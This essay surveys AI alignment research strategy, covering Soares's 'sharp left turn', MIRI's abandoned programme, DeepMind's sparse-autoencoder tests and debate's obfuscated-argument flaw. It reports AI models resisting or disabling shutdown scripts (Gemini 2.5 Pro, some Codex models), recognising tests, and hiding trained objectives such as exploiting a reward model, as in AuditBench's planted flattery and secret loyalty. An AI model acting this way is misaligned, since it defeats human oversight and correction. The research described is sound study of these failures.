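Soares thinks few researchers attempt the most important problem. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will rapidly extend to new areas, while its training to pursue the intended goals fails to keep up. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and compares it to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but once humans were intelligent enough, they invented birth control.

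In *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022), Soares considered about a dozen plans and asked whether each would help with this problem:

- **Training AI to be truthful.** This requires a way to keep an AI aimed at a chosen goal after the sharp left turn, and he thinks nobody can do that even for a goal as simple as making diamonds.
- **Training a second system to report what the first one knows.** The second system may stop understanding the first just as the first develops new concepts.
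- **Dividing AI into many narrow services.** This tries to avoid the problem, and he expects the services to be either too weak to matter or dangerous themselves.
- **Interpretability.** He strongly supports it, but thinks it would solve the problem only if the tools still worked after the sharp left turn and gave people enough understanding to redirect the system. It would also need a system whose design made this possible.
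- **Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions.** According to this theory, facts about the world largely determine which concepts any mind will find useful. Soares doubts it, but thinks it would solve a large part of the problem if it were correct.

He wrote that interpretability researchers were aiming at much easier targets, and that their progress was consistent with never reaching the harder ones. Sparse autoencoders have performed poorly against simple baselines, which fits that concern but does not show that the whole direction will fail.

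Soares did not consider alignment extraordinarily hard. He described his fear as "death by problem not assailed", and wrote that he might be hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent approaches to the central problem, even if he doubted each of them. That hope would be reasonable, because a hundred independent approaches with a 1% chance of success each would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

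His verdict on the existing plans deserves less confidence. He wrote most of the essay as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, checked only a few with the real people, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some proposals. He described his own view without trying to argue for it fully.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the researchers behind the truthfulness plan, replied that he had never meant it to solve the hard part of alignment. He did not see that part clearly, and feared that a premature attempt would produce work he would later consider irrelevant. He preferred to build up related knowledge and return to the hard part from time to time, which is a reasonable strategy if researchers do return to it.

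Another objection is that theorists disagree about what the hard parts are. Paul Christiano, a leading proponent of ELK, wrote a list of 27 disagreements with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. If most theorists are wrong about the central problem, a researcher who insists on working only on what they believe it to be could waste years. A critic of Wentworth guessed that alignment researchers had lost about as much through this stubbornness as through streetlighting, and MIRI's research programme later stalled.

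*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* agrees with Soares that barely anyone is tackling the core difficulty, but it blames theory that has little connection to real models, and it favors experiments. People can therefore agree that the field is neglecting its main problem and still disagree about which work to stop.

Soares does not expect much more warning before the sharp left turn, so the good behaviour of current models is only weak evidence against his view. For the same reason, he may be unable to convince sceptics in time, even if he is right.

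### What companies and funders reward

Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company consulting two safety experts. One believes that alignment is very hard and that the company should not be racing to build AGI. The company can, with some effort, read the other's views as allowing it. It adopts those views, perhaps in an even more convenient form, and carries on. The executive could make this choice sincerely. Even a reviewer who thought Wentworth's essay did more harm than good accepted that AI companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy.

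*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2010) uses an economic model to argue that markets explore too few alternative technologies. A firm that develops an alternative long before anyone needs it may find that a later innovation has replaced it by the time it could be profitable, so firms prefer technologies that pay off now. Aligning superhuman AI resembles such an investment because a company can't sell the result yet, while it can profit immediately from a chatbot that follows instructions better. But the model is about profit-seeking firms, and much alignment research depends on nonprofit funders.

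Even nonprofit funders may favour quick results. New alignment researchers often live on grants that last about six months, so they soon have to apply for another. One wrote that they would have stopped chasing publications sooner if short grants had not required visible progress. Researchers also tend not to publish failures, so newcomers may choose a method without knowing that others have tried it and failed. Slow feedback makes these problems worse. The economist Robin Hanson notes that when nobody will know for years who was right, people gain more by supporting what is popular in their organisation than by being correct.

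### Could a field with so much weak work still succeed?

The AI researcher Leo Gao agreed with Wentworth that much alignment research is streetlighting, but denied that this means the field is failing. He argued that most work in any field is poor, but a few people do good work anyway. He estimated that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, contribute nothing towards AGI, yet AI has advanced extremely fast. Wentworth replied that the problem was that the most popular work was bad, not that there was so much bad work. Gao answered that the same had been true of AI, where many academics disliked OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an early paper on how performance improves with scale, which later proved very important.

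Gao also compared Wentworth's criticism to many language researchers' past dismissal of neural networks. They argued that the networks learned only surface patterns and that making them larger was not progress towards real understanding. Their view was reasonable, because the networks did make basic mistakes, but it was wrong. Research may make progress on a hard problem even when it doesn't seem to address that problem.

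The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss a whole direction with confidence. It is a weaker reason for optimism, because Gao chose an example he already knew had succeeded. AI researchers could also measure whether larger networks predicted text better, whereas alignment researchers have no score they trust as much.

Gao and Wentworth have fairly similar views on interpretability, and their disagreement about it is largely over how much time is left. Wentworth wrote that the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

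Other critics reject the idea that alignment needs a single solution. They hope to combine many imperfect methods until an AI system is trustworthy enough to help with further alignment research. Small gains can add up to a large one. If five methods each prevent a fifth of the disasters that the others would miss, the remaining risk is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or a third of what it was. But if half of the original risk comes from a problem that none of the methods affects, the remaining risk is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.66. Reducing the risk by a third would still be very worthwhile. Soares and Wentworth would probably say that the unaffected share is much larger than half.

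One would also expect slow progress from a small, young field working on such a hard problem. By one estimate, about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in about 2022, compared with about five a decade earlier. But this explanation becomes weaker as the field grows. Growth should bring faster progress on the central problem if a shortage of people was the main obstacle, but it will not if most of the remaining work has to be done in sequence.

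One sceptic thought that growth had made the field less original. When others pointed to the many new research groups, the sceptic replied that nearly all of them were pursuing directions at least five years old. Someone could check this by listing each group's directions and finding out when each was first proposed.

### What data exist on researchers' choices?

The best data on new researchers come from MATS, a programme that pairs them with experienced mentors. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024), a survey of its alumni, found that 68% had published alignment research. About 40% had a bachelor's degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. In other figures on MATS alumni, 49% were in jobs or internships on AI alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and only 1.4% were working to make AI more capable.

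Wentworth blames the field's direction mainly on recruitment through student clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has. He thinks typical science undergraduates lack the technical skill to make progress on the hard problems, and would rather recruit people at about the level of a physics postdoc. Someone from MATS replied that only about 20% of participants in the previous four or so programmes were undergraduates, and that in general about half of those accepted were working professionals. Wentworth therefore seems to have been wrong about who enters the field, at least through MATS.

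None of these figures can test the story of Alice and Bob. We would expect a high publication rate if the programme trains good researchers, but also if it favours people who choose easy problems. The employment figures count an alumnus who gave up ELK for an easier alignment problem the same as one who kept working on it.

A better study would record the problem each new researcher chooses and have experts with opposing views rate its difficulty and importance before the work begins. It would then track for several years who gets funding, who switches problems and why. If the selection model is right, people who start on hard problems will leave them more often than equally able people who start on easy ones, and the gap will be smaller among those with longer grants. To test the story of Carol, the study could record in advance what evidence each researcher says would make them switch,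 then check whether those who switched had found such evidence.

Even this study could not settle which problems are important. But if people who disagree as much as Soares and Gao rated the same projects, their ratings would show how much current work both sides consider worthwhile.

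## What do abandoned research programmes show about how failure is recognised?

Until someone runs such a study, the best evidence about how researchers discover that a direction is not working comes from the few who have said so publicly. Three cases offer enough detail to compare. MIRI gave up a secret research programme, Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and researchers kept pursuing a proposal to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other.

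### MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent

Developers train nearly all modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to reduce its errors. This can produce a very capable system that nobody understands. In 2017 MIRI began a programme to find an alternative. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described the hope of finding a new basic method of optimisation, as widely applicable as gradient descent but designed from the start to be transparent and possible to align. Researchers would test their ideas by building small software systems, which they did not expect to compete with ordinary machine learning or even to recognise pictures of cats any time soon.

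MIRI wanted "deconfusion", which Soares explained as becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. At ten he was as confused about it as the best mathematicians of 1700, but by twenty he had learned concepts from later mathematicians that cleared up his confusion. He thought that people were still confused in this way about "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI system. If MIRI could resolve that confusion before anyone built AGI, it could pass the understanding on to the developers who would need it.

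The programme showed encouraging signs. It grew out of ideas that a colleague had begun to explore about three years earlier, and new lines of inquiry kept opening up. While working on them, Soares stumbled on a solution to an older problem on MIRI's list. The programme could also use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas MIRI's previous research had needed a rare kind of mathematician. Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon, but that people would have to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations.

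A year later his report was mixed. In December, MIRI (2019) told donors that Soares had "a sense of steady progress" and felt less confused each week than the week before. For example, the researchers might notice that order theory, a branch of mathematics about ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. But Soares had expected faster progress and earlier exciting results, and he was disappointed by how much time had gone into clearing up his own confusions. He now expected exciting results "reasonably soon".

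MIRI was still growing. It had added eight researchers in two years and planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021. In April 2020 it announced its largest grant so far, $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy (MIRI, 2020).

Eight months after that, in the December update from MIRI (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Part of the reason was that the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. He did not cite a failed experiment or a proof that the idea was impossible. The judgement depended on their deadline as much as on the research, so someone who expected AGI in 2080 could have looked at the same three years of work and carried on.

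Soares was also unsure whether the project had failed because MIRI had carried it out badly, because the subject was too difficult, or because the underlying theory was wrong. Poor execution would be a reason to try again with a different team, and a difficult subject might only need more time, but a wrong theory would be a reason for everyone to stop. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and some staff kept trying to rescue the work while others left or started different experiments. After three years of work by a sizeable team, other researchers therefore had very little evidence about whether the idea was any good.

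### Why outsiders could not check MIRI's progress

By 2018, MIRI had decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a particular reason to release them. Soares argued that a better theory of optimisation might make AI more capable as well as safer, and that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about what was safe to share. He also doubted that outsiders would miss much. He compared MIRI's results to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electromagnetism became easy for others to use only after James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations.

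Soares acknowledged that, as a result, MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support, and researchers elsewhere would give less feedback. Of these effects, the reduced feedback probably did the most to make failure hard to notice. Soon afterwards, one writer who advised donors pointed out that a team with nothing worth publishing would look the same from outside as a team with valuable secrets.

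Outsiders could inspect MIRI's earlier research, though with difficulty. Open Philanthropy found it so hard to evaluate that it arranged an extensive review of five of MIRI's best results from 2015 and 2016. It then made a $500,000 grant despite strong reservations. No one could review the 2017 programme in this way without seeing its results.

A later MIRI project suggests that outside criticism can help researchers recognise failure. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Kwa describes a year in a small team that Soares loosely mentored from September 2022. The team began by trying to characterise the sharp left turn. Its members would take up a problem, decide that it was intractable or irrelevant, and drop it after a few days or months. After about six months, Kwa concluded that the project was not producing enough concrete problems to work on,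 and he went part-time. When the team eventually discussed its work with an outside researcher, the researcher raised so many objections that Kwa said he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier.

Secrecy had made such conversations less likely. Before sharing an idea, the team had to work out how much of it came from something Soares had told them in confidence, and Kwa says this discouraged them from sharing anything. His account is one person's view of a different project, and he also blames the team's inexperience and trouble communicating with Soares. It is still the most direct evidence that a MIRI researcher would have changed course earlier after hearing from an outsider. It is less clear whether the organisation's leaders would have done so, since MIRI had started a related programme despite Open Philanthropy's reservations about the published work.

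Not everyone at MIRI regards the outcome as a mistake. In a discussion of the fundraiser held by MIRI (2025), an employee called a research push of 2020 and 2021, apparently the same programme despite the dates, "absolutely the right bet" even though it had produced essentially nothing. That position is coherent, because a project with a 5% chance of a huge benefit can be worth starting even though it will probably fail. But to judge the bet fairly, we would need to know what chance MIRI gave it at the start, and Soares had only called success "very possible", which is too vague to score. The employee's impression is that MIRI staff are fairly well calibrated when they give a project a percentage chance of success, but outsiders would need a record of those percentages to check this.

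The programme has no clear end date. MIRI (2024) writes that it began scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, whereas MIRI (2025) describes technical research as its main focus until about 2022. In 2023 MIRI began moving towards communications and policy, and in early 2024 it announced that these would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research, at MIRI and everywhere else, was going far too slowly to prevent a disaster. They now wanted governments to agree to suspend development of the most advanced AI. MIRI continued only some of its alignment research.

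MIRI made this turn partly because the 2017 programme had failed, but it was also encouraged by how seriously the public and politicians had begun to take the risk after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. MIRI could still raise money after the failure. According to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), a December campaign raised $3.4 million including matching funds, and two further donors then gave $12.9 million.

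### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Many interpretability researchers began using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from late 2023 onward. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was among the most committed, and in mid-2024 it released a large, free collection of SAEs for the company's Gemma models. The most ambitious hope was that SAE features would be the true set of concepts inside a network, which would let researchers read off which concepts a model was using. But researchers had no ground truth for those concepts, so they couldn't tell how closely the SAE features matched them.

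Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who belonged to this team, asked the easier question of whether SAEs could already do something useful better than simpler methods could. They reasoned that this should be possible if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception. They looked for a task that had a measurable result, mattered to people outside interpretability, and seemed to suit SAEs. They chose to detect whether a user's request was harmful, including when the user disguised it with a "jailbreak" that was not in the detector's training data.

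They had a specific reason to expect SAEs to do well. An ordinary linear probe is "dense", meaning it can use every number in the model's internal activity. It might therefore learn accidental patterns in its training examples, such as a difference in punctuation between harmful and harmless requests, and fail when those patterns changed. A probe limited to a few SAE features would have to rely on the most important concepts, such as danger or violence, which should still be present in unfamiliar requests.

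The team trained its probes on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on about 1,000 more of the same kind and on 3,850 from different sources, with different jailbreaks. To make the task harder, the researchers included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to rewrite a dangerous question in capital letters. They measured success by the chance that a probe would score a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. That chance is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

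The dense probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. The team had expected SAEs to have the advantage on unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues then trained the SAEs further on chat data, because the original ones had not been trained on Gemma's own replies in conversations. This closed only about half the gap. They also trained a dense probe on the SAEs' reconstruction of the model's activity instead of the activity itself. The probe's score hardly changed on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones. The SAEs had evidently lost some of the information that the dense probe used.

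The differences were not enormous, and the team noted that the comparison was unfair to SAEs in one way. The researchers had inspected an early version of the data and found that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, which the team might never have noticed without the SAEs. They removed such clues before the final test, and this probably helped the dense probe more than it helped the SAEs.

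They were also less sure afterwards that the test was good. "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have lost. Or the concepts may exist in the network but the SAEs missed them or learned them badly, so better SAEs might win. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

### From one bad result to a decision

The DeepMind team wrote that its own experiment would not have been enough to make it change direction. Other groups had reached similar conclusions at about the same time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues, covered many more datasets and found that SAE probes were rarely better, mainly when many of the training labels were wrong and possibly when there was little data. Two other teams had got negative results when using SAEs to make a model forget something or to steer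 its behaviour. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception, found that linear probes were also better than SAE probes at detecting deception.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why several weak results can justify a decision that one cannot. Suppose that SAEs would fail to beat simple methods in 50% of such tests if they were a major advance, and in 90% if they were not. Someone who begins with even odds and sees one failure should raise the probability that they are not a major advance to 64%. After four independent failures the odds are

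(0.9 / 0.5)⁴ ≈ 10.5 to 1,

or a probability of about 91%. The results were probably not fully independent, because a fault shared by the SAEs of that period would have affected several of them, so the real case was weaker than this. But the team's reasoning was much the same. If SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find a convincing task on which they won.

In March 2025 the team announced that it was deprioritising basic research on SAEs. It thought the field had probably invested too much in them, and turned to other subjects, such as comparing the insides of two versions of a model. It still expected to use SAEs to investigate puzzling behaviour, and would consider returning to the research if someone made progress on their main faults. It did not say that SAEs were useless or that everybody should stop working on them, and it admitted that it is extremely hard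 to tell a fundamental fault from one that can be fixed.

### The case for SAEs since then

The best argument for SAEs is that detecting harmful requests was the wrong kind of task for them. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples, so it can reveal something nobody thought to look for, like the question marks in DeepMind's data. A more important example is that SAE features helped Anthropic discover that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was recognising its tests. On this view, SAEs are for discovery, and researchers can switch to a method that needs less compute once they know what they have found.

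Even here, though, SAEs need to beat a baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in datasets by looking at the passages to which an ordinary probe responded most strongly. And once Anthropic knew what to look for, a method that needed less compute also gave it patterns for suppressing the model's suspicion. Nobody has measured well how often SAEs lead researchers to an important fact they would otherwise have missed. That would be a fairer test of discovery than accuracy on a known task, but it is much harder to run because someone has to decide afterwards what the researchers would have found anyway.

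More recent evidence has weakened the more ambitious hope for SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from features they had chosen themselves, so they knew which features an SAE should find. SAEs trained on this data reconstructed most of its variation but recovered only 9% of the features. This is direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct data well without finding the right features. It is less conclusive about language models, whose real features may be easier or harder to find than artificial ones. SAEs may also still be useful for discovery, since even a small share of the features may include some that matter.

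Other researchers have continued to improve the design of SAEs. Smith and colleagues themselves were encouraged by "Matryoshka" SAEs, which learn broad and specific features together. These made substantial progress on a known fault in which a general feature fails to respond to some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature responds instead. Researchers still disagree about whether such improvements make SAEs better than simple methods on important tasks.

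### Was the SAE result foreseeable?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has argued that the disappointing outcome was foreseeable. If he is right, the field could have avoided much of the wasted effort by listening to its critics. His claim is easy to make in hindsight, so the fairest evidence is what critics wrote beforehand.

Casper's predictions from May 2024 are the most useful record because he made them ten months before DeepMind's decision and rightly doubted that Anthropic's paper would show SAEs competing with other methods.

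But Casper was predicting what one paper would contain. A team may leave out a comparison because its method would lose or because it was busy with something else, so a low probability that Anthropic would publish a win doesn't imply a low probability that SAEs could win. He also gave some of these successes a one in four or one in five chance, which is pessimistic but far from certain. The DeepMind researchers, who knew SAEs as well as almost anyone, expected SAE probes to have the advantage on unfamiliar prompts and were surprised when they didn't.

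The record therefore supports a weaker claim than Hendrycks's. In early 2024 a well-informed person could reasonably have expected SAEs to disappoint, but could not have been sure. That person could certainly have seen that finding out would require a comparison against simple baselines. The field could have run this comparison earlier, since there was no obvious obstacle once good SAEs for a chat model existed in mid-2024. DeepMind's experiment used an openly available model of moderate size and fewer than 9,000 prompts, and linear probes are older than the SAE boom.

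### A flaw in AI debate, and a partial repair

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The human judge might be unable to follow the full argument, which could have millions of steps. But if one debater makes a false claim, the other can point to the faulty part of the argument, then to the faulty part of that part, and so on until the dispute is small enough for the judge to check. In theory, the judge could then trust the whole argument after reading only one short path through it.

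This depends on the honest debater being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. They found several problems they could fix by changing the rules, and one they could not. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that had to contain an error, but neither side could locate it. They called these obfuscated arguments and described the problem in December 2020. MIRI quoted Barnes's summary in the same newsletter where it reported that it was scaling back its own programme.

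Suppose an argument needs all 1,000 of its steps to be right, and exactly one is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but cannot find the wrong step. If she picks a step at random for the judge to examine, she has a 0.1% chance of exposing the error. Otherwise, the judge sees a correct step and may side with the dishonest debater.

Barnes noted that some arguments would still be safe. Random checks work if the argument is short. They also work if it is so robust that its conclusion can be false only when many of its steps are. If at least 300 of the 1,000 steps would have to be wrong, for example, ten random checks would find an error

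1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

of the time. But the original hope had been that debate would work for any argument whose individual steps people could understand, however large it was. The discovery removed that hope, at least for the rules that existed then.

Research on debate continued afterwards. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a new set of rules called prover-estimator debate. One AI system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each claim a probability of being true, and no longer has to say which one is false. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

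In the example above, the estimator could give every step a 99.9% chance of being right. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 1,000 steps were right would be

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

so the estimator can cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the mistake. The prover cannot easily object, because it does not know where the mistake is either. The important gain is in the amount of computation. Under the old rules, an honest debater might have to solve an impossibly hard problem to defeat a dishonest one that had done little work. Under the new ones, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with an amount of computation similar to its opponent's.

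The proof holds only under certain assumptions, mainly that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the probability of its conclusion. The 1,000-step argument is far from stable. If the estimator raises its probability for each step from 99.9% to 99.99%, the probability of the conclusion rises from 37% to 90%, and nobody can judge single steps that precisely. Stable arguments resemble the robust ones that Barnes had already set apart, so the repair reduces the problem without removing it. The result is also mathematical, and it is still unknown how often the arguments that matter in practice are stable.

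Dropping debate in 2020 would have been reasonable, since its inventors had found a serious flaw and had no solution. Even a partial solution took more than four years. But researchers could work on the flaw because they knew which step of the reasoning had failed, could state what a solution would have to do, and could prove whether a new set of rules did it.

### Who noticed, and could they have noticed sooner?

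In all three cases, the people who reported the problems were working on the direction themselves. This is partly because insiders understood the methods best, and at MIRI nobody else could see the work. They also deserve credit for speaking up, because each group had reasons to keep quiet. MIRI had received its largest grant only months before, and DeepMind's team had built and released the tools it was now criticising.

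The evidence of failure differed greatly between programmes. MIRI's leaders compared how fast they felt they were becoming less confused with how much time they thought was left. Researchers can feel less and less confused for years without approaching a result, so this signal was almost bound to come late. DeepMind's team compared sparse autoencoders with a rival method on a task with known answers, and anyone with the same model could repeat the comparison. Barnes and Christiano had people try to win debates dishonestly, which is a good way to find a weakness because it gives someone a reason to look for it.

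These differences affected what other researchers could learn. Barnes and Christiano identified a precise cause that others could try to remove. DeepMind's results were consistent with several causes, some of them fixable, which is why reasonable people still disagree about SAEs. MIRI could not say whether its theory or its execution was at fault, and since most of the work stayed private, nobody else could find out.

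MIRI's leaders might have recognised the problem about a year earlier. By December 2019 Soares knew that the results he had hoped for were late, but his new expectation was only "reasonably soon", with no date or description of what he expected to see. The working habits that the pandemic forced on MIRI may eventually have helped. Staff who had moved to the countryside to live and work together reported shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was abandoning the 2017 programme. Stopping a year earlier would have saved at most $7.7 million, MIRI's total spending in 2020 and a five-year high, and probably much less. The loss of researchers' time may have been greater than the loss of money.

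For SAEs, the delay was probably between a few months and a year, counting from when good SAEs for chat models became available. Debate's inventors had a working proposal in 2018 and knew about the flaw by the end of 2020. They might have found it sooner by asking people to cheat from the start, but they had to fix simpler problems with the rules before the flaw became visible.

Three cases are too few to show how long researchers usually take to recognise failure, and they are not a random sample. They are on record because someone publicly reported the failure and explained it. Teams that never noticed, or that noticed and quietly moved on, left no comparable record, so the typical delay is probably longer than these cases suggest.

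## How can researchers test whether a direction is working?

Researchers studying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at Google DeepMind and researchers studying debate found weaknesses in their methods because they had set up tests that those methods could fail. MIRI had no such test for its 2017 programme. Alignment researchers can choose from several kinds of test, but each can reject a direction that would have helped or pass one that will not.

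### Proxy tasks and time limits

A proxy task stands in for a goal that researchers cannot yet test. They can attempt the task now and measure the result. The DeepMind team that had cut back its SAE research later organised its work around such tasks. Its leader, Neel Nanda, described the approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* in December 2025.

The team first asks what would have to go right for very capable AI to be safe, and picks one goal, which it calls a North Star. One example is to stop future models from believing they are being tested. The team then looks for a task on today's models that tracks progress toward the goal. For this example, the task could be to suppress that belief in a current model and see whether its behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

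Before starting a task, the researchers ask whether success would make them more confident that they were closer to the goal. Reconstruction error, the usual measure of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), fails this check because nobody knows what a somewhat smaller error implies about what an SAE can do. Nanda thinks he learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to improve such scores. He learned more once the team asked what SAEs were useful for.

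A proxy task can also test understanding. Researchers who think they understand a mechanism inside a model can predict what will happen when they interfere with it, then check. They can also imitate conditions they expect to face later. For example, people may one day be unable to interpret what a superhuman system writes, so a team could avoid reading a current model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model.

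Curiosity-driven research often has no proxy task at the start, so Nanda's team gives it a time limit and aims for promising early results within two weeks. The researchers then look for a task that would confirm they have found something true and useful, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they may extend the time limit, but they should do so only once, because repeated extensions can waste many months. They can still try another approach to the same problem. The team accepts that work with slower feedback needs longer limits, and its members disagree about how much open-ended exploration to give up.

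One objection to proxy tasks is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimise for it. For example, a lie detector might score very well by catching models that write "I should lie now", but miss a model that deceives people without writing down its intention. Nanda's team agrees that this is a danger, and recommends that researchers regularly look for ways their proxy could fail to reflect the goal, try it on different data, and replace it when it no longer tracks what they care about.

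That is good advice, but it works only if someone thinks of the right way for the proxy to fail. One critic pointed out that the method includes no rule for recognising when a proxy has stopped tracking the goal. Researchers can partly fix this by keeping a second proxy for the same goal and never optimising for it. If accuracy on the first proxy rises from 70% to 95% over a year while accuracy on the second stays at 70%, the team has probably been learning the quirks of the first.

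### Strong baselines

A score on a proxy task means little until researchers know what a simpler method would have scored. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) recommends measuring a ceiling as well as a baseline, by replacing a difficult component with a cheat, such as looking up the correct answers. Suppose a monitoring system catches 80% of incidents when it uses a linear probe to detect deception, and would catch 83% with a detector that was always right. A better detector could then add at most three percentage points, so the team should improve some other part of the system.

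The simplest baseline is often to read what the model wrote. Nanda's team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through a list of maths problems, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. Before trying more elaborate methods, the researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they added that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. This explanation may not hold for every model, since other researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

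Comparing a new method with a strong baseline can lead researchers to abandon a direction too early. Linear probes are old and reliable, while a new method may need years of work before it outperforms its rivals, as neural networks did. Another critic of Nanda's approach fears that interpretability research will survive only where it outperforms methods that never had to explain anything, and that researchers will stop learning how models work. Teams can reduce this risk by also testing whether an explanation predicts something new. Researchers also commonly overrate their own method because they spend longer tuning it than the baseline, so a fair comparison should give both the same effort.

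### Random baselines

A random baseline helps show whether a method would have given a similar result if there had been nothing to find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied this test to SAEs. An SAE has an encoder, which turns a network's activity into features, and a decoder, which turns the features back into activity. The researchers fixed one of these at random values and trained only the other. When they used five features at a time to detect a concept, the partly random SAEs did only 3–8% worse than fully trained ones. In another version, the decoder could move only slightly from its random starting point. The language model worked as well, and sometimes better, when it ran on this version's reconstruction of its activity as when it ran on an ordinary SAE's.

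Because partly random SAEs score nearly as well as fully trained ones, a high score is weak evidence that training found the right features. But the partly random SAEs still learned a good deal through the half that the researchers trained, so the small gap in scores doesn't show that a fully trained SAE's features are meaningless.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the idea into a general statistical test. Its title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity. They had done this deliberately, to show what can happen when researchers make thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. To check an interpretability method for the same fault, researchers apply it to the real network and record how well its explanation fits. They then apply it to B networks with random weights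 and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks with an equal or better fit) / (B + 1).

If four of 99 random networks do at least as well as the real one, p is 5/100, or 0.05. If none does, p is 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 networks.

A high p is a serious warning, because the method would also have "explained" networks that had learned nothing. A low p is less informative, because trained and random networks differ in so many ways that an explanation can easily fit the trained network better and still be wrong about how it works.

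### Planted faults

Researchers can train a known fault into a model and see whether others can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in the automatic system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this objective. For example, the model had learned that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong.

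Four teams then tried to find the objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, failed.

The experiment was encouraging evidence that people can uncover a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to show which kind of access mattered, especially since the unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the data. Nanda's team admired the experiment but noted that a small part of the training data was obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a clever search for them. Developers looking for a fault that arose on its own might have no such documents to find.

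In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted faults on a larger scale. They trained 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, into copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the planted behaviour and succeeded if any guess was right.

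| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus getting the model to write the user's side, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
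| Any of these three techniques without the second AI model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversation, plus pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave the agent little benefit on any type of model, although they had helped people find the hidden objective in the earlier experiment. The two results are compatible because a tool's benefit also depends on who uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed useful evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent. The agent sometimes hardly used a tool, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak investigator, and a more capable one might do better with the same tool.

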